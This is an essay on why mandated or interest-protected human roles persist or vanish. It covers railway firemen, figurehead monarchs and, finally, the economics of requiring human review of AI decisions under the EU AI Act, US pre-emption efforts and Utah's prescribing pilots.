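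Most lift operator jobs disappeared within about 25 years of 1950. The economist James Bessen compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance he could attribute mainly to automation. A few operators remain in old apartment buildings where residents like having them. The US Capitol also kept operators in automatic lifts for members of Congress, who controlled the budget that paid for them. Jobs like these, kept because they serve someone's interests, have been stable, but they are a tiny fraction of the occupation.

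| Job | What kept it | When machines could do most of the work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen, most states | Contract | By 1960 | 18,000 jobs gone within about two years of the 1963 award; 5,000 left in 1985 |
| Firemen, Arkansas | Statute | By 1960 | Required until 1972 |
| Pump attendants, New Jersey | Statute | 1970s | Still required |
| Pump attendants, Oregon | Statute | 1970s | Rural self-service from 2018, statewide from 2023, with some attendants still required |
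| Lift operators | Owners, tenants and unions | About 1950 in busy buildings | Mostly gone by the mid-1970s |

Statutes preserved jobs the longest in this small group, but the jobs also differed in cost. A railway paid thousands of dollars a year for the fireman on each crew, while a pump attendant costs each driver a few cents a gallon.

### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock explained why protection of this kind is hard to remove in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). Suppose a city limits the number of taxi permits, and each permit lets its owner earn an extra £5,000 a year. If investors expect a 5% return, a permit will sell for about £100,000. The original recipients make a large gain, but later buyers pay £100,000 and earn only a normal return.

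If the city then lifts the limit, the current owner loses £100,000, although she never made an unusual profit, so she will fight hard to keep the limit. A passenger who would save £20 a year has little reason to attend a meeting about it, even if passengers together would gain more than the owners would lose. The rule therefore stays, even though the gains from it were temporary.

Occupational licences work similarly. A barber who has paid for a thousand hours of training to get a licence would find it worth less if anyone could legally cut hair without one. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found eight cases in forty years where a state had stopped licensing an occupation altogether. If each of the fifty states licensed only fifty occupations, those eight would be about 0.3% of 2,500 licensing requirements.

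Repeal doesn't always last, either. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983, and its legislature voted in 2024 to bring the licences back after authorities found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home. The Colorado case suggests that repeal can be rare because some licences are useful.

This count measures how long rules last, but jobs can be lost while the rules remain. A licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy the service it covers. Machines can let fewer licensed people do the same work without any change in the law. Competitors can also avoid the rules. New York kept its limit on taxi permits, but the price of a permit fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 four years later, as passengers switched to Uber and similar services that didn't need one.

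Tullock's mechanism only partly fits the case of the firemen. Each fireman had thousands of dollars a year at stake and years of seniority that he couldn't take to another industry, so the firemen fought, as Tullock would predict. But the cost fell on about 130 railways, each with millions of dollars at stake. The railways paid for lawyers, economists and repeated campaigns over a quarter of a century, and eventually won.

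This explanation fits New Jersey's pump attendants less well. At $16 an hour, an attendant earns about $33,000 in a full year, about 370 times what a three-driver household would save from repeal. She would lose less than that if the ban were repealed, because she could probably find another job at a similar wage, and she never paid for a licence. She also has no union to fight for her. The ban lasts mainly because most voters want it, and because those who don't would save too little to campaign for repeal.

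### How far the past is a guide to AI

The best-known cases probably make legal protection seem to last longer than it usually does. New Jersey's gas station attendants are famous because their job still exists. Fire codes in many other states also barred self-service in the 1960s, but few people remember the attendants who lost their jobs when those states relaxed the codes. Full-crew laws for freight trains were also rare by the 1960s. In January 1967, only seven states had one for trains on the main line. A fair estimate would need a list of every such rule, including those that legislatures dropped after two or three years, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

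The workers in these cases also had power that a human in an AI-run institution might lack. Firemen could stop the railways because trains couldn't run without crews. If AI did all the other work, a strike by the remaining humans would be effective only where the law required their approval. Doctors who must approve every denial of an insurance claim could refuse to sign, and the insurer would have to pay the claims or break the law. But the doctors would lose that bargaining power if the statute were repealed, whereas the firemen's union still had most of its power after Arkansas repealed its laws.

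The number of workers also affects whether a job keeps its legal protection, because a union of tens of thousands can fund campaigns and swing local elections. Human directors of AI-run companies might be numerous too, but each would work for a different owner who could replace them, and they would have little in common. Doctors and lawyers are in a much stronger position, since they already have wealthy professional bodies and the public generally wants them involved.

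The pump attendants are the more encouraging precedent for roles whose holders can't strike, because other people defend the rule that requires attendants. But drivers in New Jersey meet an attendant every time they buy petrol and would notice if he were gone. A patient whose insurer denies a claim never sees whether a doctor read the file. Voters are less likely to defend a role they never see, and they can't report an employer for leaving it empty.

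The savings from removing the human may also grow much faster than they did in these cases. A self-service pump today saves roughly the same few minutes of labour as one from 1980, so the cost of the New Jersey rule has stayed small. AI systems, however, become cheaper and more capable every few months. A rule that costs an insurer 1% of its budget this year could cost it far more in ten years, relative to a rival that ignores the rule. The firemen's case is closer to this. Their contract cost the railways almost nothing in 1937, when there were 218 diesels, but became intolerable to them once diesels had taken over.

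None of these workers had the power to decide anything important. The law requires an attendant only to fill the tank. That these jobs lasted for decades is evidence about rules that require a person to be present. It gives no reason to expect that a director or a medical reviewer would keep her influence for as long as she kept her job.

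## How long have powerless rulers been kept by those who held power?

Powerful people have often kept a king or emperor in office while making the decisions themselves. Whoever commanded the army could usually have removed the ruler, but kept him because he was useful or because removing him looked dangerous. The fear of a revolt works like the expected penalty, *p*, in the earlier inequality, although no law imposes it. These are some of the oldest examples of interest-driven retention, and in many cases historians know how the arrangement ended.

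### The Merovingian kings, to 751

The mayors of the palace began as household managers to the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France, western Germany and the Low Countries. After the mayor Pippin II won a decisive battle in 687, his family dominated the kingdom for 64 years before one of them took the crown.

The best-known description of the late kings comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's descendant Charlemagne. In Fordham University's online edition of his biography, *The Life of the Emperor Charles*, the king has his title, his long hair and beard, and a throne on which to "play the ruler". In an older translation, under the spelling Eginhard, the king also gives ambassadors the answers he has been told to give, and lives on an income that the mayor allows him "at his pleasure". Einhard probably exaggerated. Jones points out in a thesis on the Merovingians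 that he was promoting the new dynasty at the expense of the old one.

The mayors had reason to be careful. Around 656 a mayor called Grimoald put his own son on the throne and was executed by his rivals. When the king died in 737, Charles Martel left the throne empty and, according to the medieval history blog cdalebrittain, ruled for several years in the dead king's name. But after Charles died, his sons faced revolts, and in 743 they crowned another Merovingian, Childeric III, apparently because the unrest made a king worth having again.

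By 751 Charles's son Pippin had found a better source of legitimacy. He asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope answered that the title should go to the man who had the power. Pippin became king with the Church's blessing, and Childeric went to a monastery with his long hair cut off. (Einhard names the pope as Stephen, but Zachary held the office at the time.)

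### The Japanese emperors, to 1868

In 1192 the Japanese court gave the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo the title of shogun, and military rulers governed for most of the next 676 years. In *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast write that emperors under the shoguns often reigned without ruling, with no role in picking the government.

The emperor gave the shogun a title that rival warlords had to respect. If the shogun had ruled by force alone, anyone with a larger army would have had as good a claim. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Davies describes the "sacral" power of a ceremonial ruler, which legitimizes the acts of those who actually govern, so that people who disagree will accept them, even if grudgingly.

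The shoguns needed an emperor, but not any particular one. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba raised an army against the shogunate and lost. The victors exiled him and deposed the reigning emperor, who was a small child, but they put another member of the imperial family on the throne.

The arrangement broke down after 1858, when the shogunate, under pressure from the United States, asked the court to endorse a trade treaty. The court refused, and the shogunate's officials signed anyway. Opponents could now attack the government while claiming to be loyal to the emperor. In January 1868 an alliance led by two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, proclaimed that it was restoring the emperor to power, and its army defeated the last shogun's. The new constitution let the emperor choose the ministers, but he remained a figurehead. Ginsburg and colleagues note that he had little influence in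 practice.

### The Mughal emperors, to 1857 and 1858

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, at first needed the Mughal emperor's signature. In 1765 Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. This let it tax millions of people as the emperor's official. The Company stopped paying him a few years later, when he moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, a rival power. In 1803 it captured Delhi and made him its pensioner.

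The East India Company needed the Mughal emperor less as its own power grew. It took the emperor's name off its coins in 1835, and by the 1850s British officials had decided that the imperial title would end with the death of Bahadur Shah II, who was already an old man.

In May 1857 Indian soldiers who had mutinied at Meerut rode to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor, who was in his eighties, their leader. He had almost no troops or money of his own, but his name gave scattered mutinies a common cause. The British retook the city in September, tried him in 1858 and exiled him to Burma. That year Parliament also transferred the government of India from the East India Company to the Crown. Queen Victoria later became Empress of India as a result of the Royal Titles Act of 1876, which Bogdanor (1997), in *The Future of Constitutional Monarchy*, credits to the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli.

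### Why a useful figurehead is a dangerous one

The Frankish mayors of the palace dropped their king once the Church offered them another source of legitimacy, and the East India Company was planning to drop the Mughal emperor once it felt secure. In India in 1857 and Japan in 1868, rivals rallied around the figurehead before the power-holder could act. Both dangers come from the ruler's usefulness as a source of legitimacy. He can provide it only while people believe in his office, and that belief also gives rivals a reason to capture him, so a power-holder cannot remove the threat without losing the reason to pay for him.

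The sociologist Max Weber thought this belief could also make it risky to remove a king. He argued that people with an interest in the existing order must fear that belief in its legitimacy will collapse if the king goes (quoted in Guillén, 2020, *Symbolic Unity, Dynastic Continuity, and Countervailing Power*).

The three arrangements lasted 64 years, 676 years with interruptions, and 54 years from the capture of Delhi, so an average would mean little. They are also famous partly because they lasted, while generals who quickly removed weak kings left no such arrangement to study.

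### The occupation of Japan, 1945 to 1947

On 10 August 1945 the Japanese government offered to surrender. Its message, reproduced by the online library ibiblio, said it had sought peace earlier "in obedience to the gracious command" of Emperor Hirohito. The government's one condition was that he keep his prerogatives as sovereign, and the Allies refused to promise that.

Four weeks later the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, could do almost anything with the emperor. The U.S. State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945) placed the emperor's authority below MacArthur's. MacArthur was to work through the Japanese government as long as that gave satisfactory results, and could act directly if it didn't.

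Occupying Japan through its existing government seemed likely to require fewer troops. In September a newspaper quoted MacArthur as saying that 200,000 regular troops could garrison Japan because he would carry out the occupation through its government. President Truman thought the statement was incorrect and would do a great deal of damage, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1945).

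The Americans could have replaced Hirohito and kept the office of emperor, as the victors of 1221 did. On 29 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that Hirohito was "not immune from arrest, trial and punishment" as a war criminal. *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from War Criminals* (dancept1, 2021) reproduces the message, which referred to Hirohito himself more than to the institution.

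In his reply of 25 January 1946, MacArthur reported no evidence that the emperor had committed war crimes, according to the National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower, Commander in Chief, U.S. Army Forces, Pacific* (2003). He also warned that charging the emperor would cause confusion in Japan and require a longer occupation with more soldiers and civilian staff. Years later, in Time's *Reunion at the Waldorf*, he recalled arguing that a trial and execution would have needed "an additional million troops". That would have made a garrison of 200,000 six times as large.

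Nobody tested these numbers, and they came from a commander who wanted to keep the emperor. But Washington's decision depended on what it believed removing him would require, and a million troops was far more than it wanted to send. Ginsburg and colleagues think keeping the emperor also won the cooperation of Japanese conservatives, even during a massive land reform that might otherwise have frightened them into resistance.

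So far the Americans had kept the emperor because it served their interests, and that could have ended when they no longer needed a quiet Japan. But MacArthur's staff drafted a new constitution in February 1946, and it took effect in May 1947. Article 1 makes the emperor "the symbol of the State and of the unity of the People", and Article 4 denies him any powers related to government. Abolishing the office would take a two-thirds vote of all members of each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum.

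The occupiers had an interest in keeping Japan's emperor, and they made keeping him a legal requirement. The requirement is unusual because the constitution that protects his office also bars him from deciding anything. A substance rule, by contrast, requires that the person in a role be able to decide otherwise.

The occupation authorities who had spared Hirohito left in 1952, but the office of emperor remained. It is hard to know how much of that is due to the constitution, because many Japanese people wanted an emperor and the office might well have survived without legal protection. The constitution did change who decided the emperor's future, which had depended largely on one general's advice to Washington in January 1946 and depended on Japanese legislators and voters after May 1947.

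### Paying a monarch who might settle a crisis

Ginsburg and colleagues also model why politicians who could abolish a powerless monarch might keep paying for one. They call the monarch's service "crisis insurance".

Two parties compete to run a country, and the total at stake between them is 1. In normal times they bargain. In a crisis they misjudge each other's strength, and at least one of them wants to fight, for example by cancelling an election. The first party wins a fight with probability *w*, and fighting costs each side *k*, so the first party can expect *w* − *k* from it. (The original uses the letters *p* and *c*, which have other meanings here.)

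Now add a monarch with no power, whom each party pays *R*. In a crisis he has a chance *q* of negotiating a settlement that gives the first party a share *S*. If he fails, they fight. In a crisis, the first party can then expect

*q*(*S* − *R*) + (1 − *q*)(*w* − *k* − *R*).

Without a monarch it would get *w* − *k*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the monarch is worth paying if

*q* × (*S* − (*w* − *k*)) > *R*.

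Ginsburg and colleagues write that when the monarch fails, the parties are as well off as they would be without one. Strictly, they are worse off by the payment *R*, so *R* has to be small.

They work out these payoffs only for a crisis, although they describe *R* as something like the annual cost of the monarchy. Parties have to pay an annual cost in quiet years too. The model can be extended to cover this by multiplying the benefit by *x*, the chance of a crisis in any one year:

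*x* × *q* × (*S* − (*w* − *k*)) > *R*.

Suppose a crisis comes one year in twenty and the monarch settles half of all crises. A settlement gives each party 0.5 of the total at stake, and a fight gives each party 0.3. The monarch's expected yearly benefit to each party is then 0.05 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.005, so each should pay at most half a percent of the total per year to keep the monarch. During a crisis, the same monarch would be worth 10% of the total to each party.

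The British monarchy costs far less than half a percent of public spending. The government's grant to it for 2025–26 was £132 million, or about 0.01%. If we take public spending as the total at stake and the two parties split the bill, a monarch with one chance in 200 of settling a crisis would be worth keeping. The model therefore suggests that monarchs survive because they cost so little. It explains their survival almost too easily, since it would also justify many other institutions at that price.

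It also leaves out the harm a monarch can do. In the example, a 2.5% chance each year that he provokes a fight that wouldn't otherwise have happened would cancel the whole benefit. The risk is real. In 1965 King Constantine II of Greece clashed with his elected prime minister and dismissed him. The crisis led to plans for new elections, but army officers seized power before the vote and abolished the monarchy six years later.

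Thailand fits the set-up best. In 1932 a coup ended absolute monarchy, and its leaders had to choose between abolishing the crown and keeping it without power. Their civilian and military factions distrusted each other, and they kept the crown. Sixty years later, after violence in the streets, the king summoned a coup leader and a protest leader and rebuked them on television. The violence subsided. In Spain in 1981, officers took the parliament hostage in King Juan Carlos's name. He appeared on television in uniform, ordered the army back to barracks and spoke to key generals one by one.

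But Juan Carlos changed what happened that night, so he was not a figurehead. A monarch can settle a crisis only if he or she still has some real influence. Barber's *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?* goes further and argues that constitutional monarchs always hold real, if limited, power. Their legal powers force them to choose a side when politicians disagree about the rules, and ministers may behave differently because the monarch *might* act. On this view, a monarch is like an overseer who can switch off a system but almost never does.

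Cambodia's king lacks even that influence. According to Ginsburg and colleagues, the prime minister in effect chooses the king, who can't provide crisis insurance and would quickly lose his throne if he asserted any power. The monarchy has still lasted since 1993, so their model can't be the whole explanation.

### How many monarchs have survived?

Ginsburg and colleagues count 42 monarchies among roughly 193 countries. Eight are absolute monarchies, mostly oil-rich, and 34 are constitutional. Fifteen of the constitutional monarchies share King Charles. Guillén counted 43 monarchies at the end of 2016. Barbados has since become a republic, and Jamaica had begun the same process by the time of the 2023 coronation, according to *Tom Ginsburg Writes About Constitutional Monarchies*.

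No single list gives the number of monarchies abolished since 1914. Guillén names 24 countries that have abandoned monarchy since 1900, but he omits seven former British realms that appear in *Countries whose Monarchies have been Abolished*, a page on an enthusiasts' website. Combining the sources gives a minimum count.

| Step | Countries |
|---|---|
| Guillén's list | 24 |
| Remove China and Portugal, which became republics before 1914 | −2 |
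| Remove Mauritania, which was already a republic at independence | −1 |
| Add Nepal, Tunisia and North Yemen | +3 |
| Add Barbados | +1 |
| Add Ireland, Malawi, Nigeria, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Uganda | +7 |
| **Total since 1914, at least** | **32** |

Cambodia and Spain are in both groups because they abolished their monarchies and later restored them, and many of the 42 became independent monarchies long after 1914. We therefore can't conclude that 42 out of 74 monarchies survived.

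The totals also include both figureheads and monarchs who govern. Gerring, Wig and colleagues (2021), in *Why Monarchy?*, list 14 countries where the monarch still has real power, including six that Ginsburg and colleagues class as constitutional. That leaves 28 countries with a largely powerless monarch. Fifteen of them share one king, so there are only about 14 such monarchs. Many of the monarchies that fell had a monarch who governed, such as the tsar of Russia, the emperor of Ethiopia and the shah of Iran.

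Giving up power may therefore have protected the monarchs who did so. Europe had only three republics just before the First World War, and today, leaving out the smallest states, it has only eight monarchies. Bogdanor attributes most of the change to defeat in war or to monarchs who resisted constitutional reform. But he warns against crediting the surviving monarchs with their countries' success. Stable countries kept their monarchs because they had no need to change their form of government, and a powerless king in a country that lost a war might have fallen too. Guillén similarly points out that the weaker Arab monarchies had fallen decades before the uprisings of 2011, which the remaining ones survived.

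Gerring and colleagues explain the decline of ruling monarchs differently. They argue that when most people were illiterate and rarely met anyone from outside their district, a royal family was one of the few things a large population could agree on. Mass communication made it practical to choose a leader in other ways. If they are right, power-holders today can find a substitute for a figurehead's legitimacy much more easily than the mayors of the palace could.

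The former British colonies offer a fairer test of how long a powerless monarch lasts, since they began independence with nearly the same monarch. *Countries whose Monarchies have been Abolished* gives dates for 11 that became republics. Uganda took one year, Nigeria three and South Africa 51, and the median was 10 years. That median covers only countries that dropped the monarch, and leaves out those that never have, such as Canada and Australia. The queen cost these governments very little, but she lived in London, and leaders who had just won independence had their own claim to speak for the nation.

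Governments support the remaining monarchs as long as they stay out of politics, and will make sure that they do, according to Morris and Hazell in *European Monarchies*. When Nepal's king took direct rule in 2005, he drove the political parties into an alliance with Maoist rebels, and the country was a republic by 2008. In 2010, while the populist Geert Wilders was negotiating to support a minority government in the Netherlands, Queen Beatrix turned to the Labour Party to try to form one instead. The attempt failed. She kept her throne, but the lower house of parliament took over choosing who leads talks to form a government, which had been one of the monarch's last remaining decisions.

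## Which kind of role lasts longer under competition?

A firm that pays for a human it could do without usually has rivals that could undercut it by operating without one. The mayors of the palace had rivals too, but none could undercut them by running a cheaper kingdom without a king. Whether the firm keeps the human depends on whether she costs more than her absence would, and the law and the firm's own interest change that comparison in different ways.

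### A model of the firm's choice

The earlier inequality, *b* + *p* > *c*, compares a human's benefit plus the expected penalty for her absence with her cost, but it covers only keeping her or removing her. A firm under a mandate has a third option, which is to keep the role but empty it of substance. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the law requires a firm to have a person review its AI system's decisions. A real reviewer costs $200,000 a year. A figurehead costs $20,000. The fine is $2 million, and each year the regulator has a 15% chance of catching a firm with nobody in the role and a 5% chance of catching one with a figurehead. If the firm cares only about money, its yearly costs are:

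- *real reviewer:* $200,000;
- *figurehead:* $20,000 + 5% × $2 million = $120,000;
- *nobody:* 15% × $2 million = $300,000.

The firm keeps someone in the post because the mandate makes leaving it vacant the most expensive option, but that person does no review. The table shows how the firm's choice changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Real reviewer | Figurehead | Nobody | The firm's choice |
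|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | Figurehead |
| Chance of catching a figurehead rises to 10% | $200,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 | Real reviewer |
| Delay also raises the real reviewer's cost to $400,000 | $400,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 | Figurehead |
| Chance of catching a figurehead then rises to 16% | $400,000 | $340,000 | $300,000 | Nobody |
| Back to 10%, but with a fine of $4 million | $400,000 | $420,000 | $600,000 | Real reviewer |

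Let *r* be the cost of a real reviewer, *n* the cost of a figurehead and *F* the fine. Let *a* be the chance of catching an absence and *m* the chance of catching a figurehead. The firm hires a real reviewer only if

*r* < *n* + *mF* and *r* < *aF*.

With *r* at $200,000, *m* must exceed 9% and *a* must exceed 10%. With *r* at $400,000, the thresholds rise to 19% and 20%. In the fourth row, the regulator has improved at spotting figureheads but not vacancies, so the firm drops the figurehead and leaves the post empty. A regulator that wants real review therefore has to improve at both or raise the fine. It also has to act quickly, because a fine that comes six years after the complaint, as Uber's did, deters less than one that comes the next spring.

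The model also assumes that a real reviewer does nothing useful for her employer. If she catches mistakes that would have cost the firm $90,000 a year, her net cost in the first row falls to $110,000. That is less than the $120,000 for a figurehead, so the firm hires her. A benefit that comes only from appearances doesn't give her this advantage, because a figurehead can supply it too.

### Why faster AI makes a real reviewer more expensive

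Suppose a lender's staff need 40 hours to prepare a decision on a business loan, and a reviewer then takes one hour to check it. The review adds 2.5% to the time. If an AI system prepares the decision in one minute and the reviewer still takes an hour, the lender takes 61 times as long as a rival that skips the review. The reviewer's salary hasn't changed, but the lender now loses customers who want an answer the same day. In the third row of the table, half of the $400,000 could be her pay and half the profit on lost business.

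A law requiring human loan review can keep a lender from losing customers to faster rivals, because it binds those rivals too. If every lender really reviews its loans, none is faster than the others. A lender that kept a reviewer voluntarily could still lose customers to rivals that didn't.

But the first lender to install a figurehead would then win business from all the others. If the speed is worth $200,000 to that lender, it is as tempted to cheat as it was when everyone else was cheating. So without enforcement, a mandate protects an honest firm only from rivals that choose to comply.

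Skilled reviewers may also become more expensive to hire. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and now hire them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software. It cites a forecast from the consultancy Gartner that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the workers they replaced with AI. If that happens, it will be interest-driven retention, since no law requires these firms to rehire anyone. But firms that pay for human review may still not get it. McClune also cites a report that several contractors whom OpenAI relied on to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

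### Is the human in the loop unstable?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the present human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) Their theory compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The theory uses these two costs to sort work into four zones.

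| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more work enters the runaway risk zone. A firm that deploys AI there without checking its output keeps the profit, while other people bear much of the harm if the output is wrong. Skipping the check is therefore rational for the firm even when it is bad for society as a whole. Early adoption fits this account, since the first AI products to spread widely were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output a user can check in seconds.

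Catalini and colleagues add two reasons why the supply of capable reviewers should shrink. In the "Missing Junior Loop", firms automate the entry-level work that trains future reviewers, which is the earlier worry about beginners extended to a whole economy. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts turn what they know into training data for systems that then replace them. Firms end up with people setting the goals, machines doing the work, and a small, overstretched group of people checking the results and answering for them. In the cost model, *r* rises as these reviewers become scarce. If the firm responds by giving each of them more cases, they become figureheads.

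The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. *Human checking can't become much faster.* This varies a great deal by field. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof whoever wrote it, but nobody has a similar tool for a business strategy.
2. *People learn to judge by doing junior work.* Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest that practice in AI simulations could replace some of it.
3. *Firms don't pay for most of the harm.* Strict liability would change this, and it is one of the remedies they propose.
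4. *AI can't reliably check AI.* They expect the checker to share the blind spots of the system it checks, which would give firms false confidence.

If the fourth assumption fails, the human's role is no safer, because a firm with a reliable and independent AI checker would have even less reason to pay a person to check. The third assumption seems to matter most for retention, because a legislature can change it. A firm that has to pay for its system's mistakes has its own reason to catch them, and Catalini and colleagues think that some companies will come to treat verification as their main competitive advantage. On that view, competition would sometimes favour the firm with the real reviewer.

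Their conclusion comes from theory, though the fall in the number of young workers in AI-exposed occupations is at least consistent with the first of the two processes they describe.

### How competition changes the law itself

So far the model has held the law fixed, but firms that find a mandate expensive can also try to delay it, override it or get an exemption.

#### The EU's postponement

The regulation nicknamed the "Digital Omnibus on AI" postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It entered into force six days before the first of those duties would have applied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), 423 members voted for the changes and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

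The case for the delay included "protecting Europe's competitiveness", as Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

The official reasons are more practical. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union blames late technical standards and late national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others for high-risk systems.

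The European Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to whether firms had what they needed to comply, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text uses fixed dates. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will have to either enforce duties that firms don't know how to meet or postpone them again.

The regulation delayed the human oversight duties without repealing them, but it weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that understanding, partly because legislators thought the old duty was too heavy for small firms. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent overseers once the postponed duties apply. For other systems, a firm that sends its staff a training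 video can now more plausibly claim to have complied.

#### US efforts to override state laws

Most American rules on human review of AI are state laws, which Congress can pre-empt, or override with a federal law. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were promoting pre-emption again after earlier attempts. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

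GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as pre-empting state laws related to AI *development*. A state law that requires a doctor to review an insurer's denials governs how the insurer uses AI, so it might survive, depending on the bill's final wording.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by September Congress was still far from agreement and President Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Such a standard could require human review in every state or replace California's and Colorado's rules with weaker ones.

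One act of Congress could end human-review rules in many states on the same day. But Congress has repeatedly failed to pass one, which shows how much the difficulty of legislating protects existing statutes.

#### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can relax a mandate without repealing it. The state's Office of AI Policy can sign an agreement that changes how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can do this only with the agency that regulates the field. The office describes the result as a controlled 12-month test and says an agreement doesn't mean the state endorses the product.

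The first prescribing agreement, with the company Doctronic, took effect in January 2026 and lets an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system prescribes by itself and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

A second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in October 2026 in which AI issues *new* prescriptions, for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

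| Patients | What the physician does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Gate |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Switch, after the event |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Audit |

If 10,000 patients use the service, a physician will have approved 1% of the prescriptions in advance.

Low prices may explain why the companies want physicians to review fewer renewals. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. A physician who costs $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $100 an hour, so three minutes of her time would cost $5, more than the fee. If she reviews one renewal in ten, the average cost falls to 50 cents per renewal. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which would pay for only about three minutes of her time.

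In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the Office of AI Policy and strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Six months later Utah had added three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, further refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). Professional bodies are among the strongest defenders of human roles, but this one's objection didn't stop the expansion.

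Utah's approach has much in its favor because it removes the physician from low-risk decisions openly, in stages that people can inspect. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Removing the physician this way is more honest than legally requiring a doctor to sign ten thousand prescriptions that nobody reads. But the stages depend on the number of patients, and a safer schedule would also depend on how many mistakes the physician found among the first 100 and the next 400.

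### Moving somewhere without the rule

A firm can also escape a mandate by moving, so no mandate can make it spend more than the move would cost. Suppose moving to a place without the rule would cost the firm in the model $150,000 a year. In the first row of the table, a figurehead costs only $120,000, so the firm stays and keeps the role in name only. In the second row, the regulator is better at catching figureheads, and the cheapest way to comply is to hire a real reviewer for $200,000, so the firm moves.

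How much competition a legally required human role can withstand depends on what the rule attaches to. A requirement for human directors attaches to the place where a company registers, and an owner can register a new company elsewhere without moving any operations. Argentina's government hoped to attract AI ventures this way before it changed course. New Jersey requires attendants to pump petrol, and a station can't avoid that rule by moving to another state and still serve drivers in New Jersey. The AI Act is more like the New Jersey rule. It applies to foreign providers that sell their systems in the EU, so a firm can escape it only by giving up European customers.

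Services that people receive online are harder to classify. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* warns that Utah's policy raises questions for pharmacies and providers that operate across state lines. A pharmacist in a neighbouring state might receive a prescription that no clinician has seen, and would have to decide whether it is valid there. If neighbouring states accept such prescriptions, Utah's exemption will weaken their mandates too.

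A company that registers abroad to escape a human-review rule still has to deal with customers who want to speak to a person.

### Could the law require automation instead?

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law is biased towards keeping humans. Legislators have written many rules that require a person in the loop and almost none that require automation, even where evidence shows machines do better. She wants the law to recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, when it outperforms people. She also wants the law to forbid human intervention in some circumstances.

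She compares AI with the people who do the job now on performance, access, explainability, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She thinks that in most debates people hold AI to an absolute standard and never ask how humans score on the same test.

Aviation offers a precedent for laws that require automation. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots therefore give up the controls where a small error would be most dangerous, but they stay in the cockpit. The law can thus require a task to be automated and still require humans to be present.

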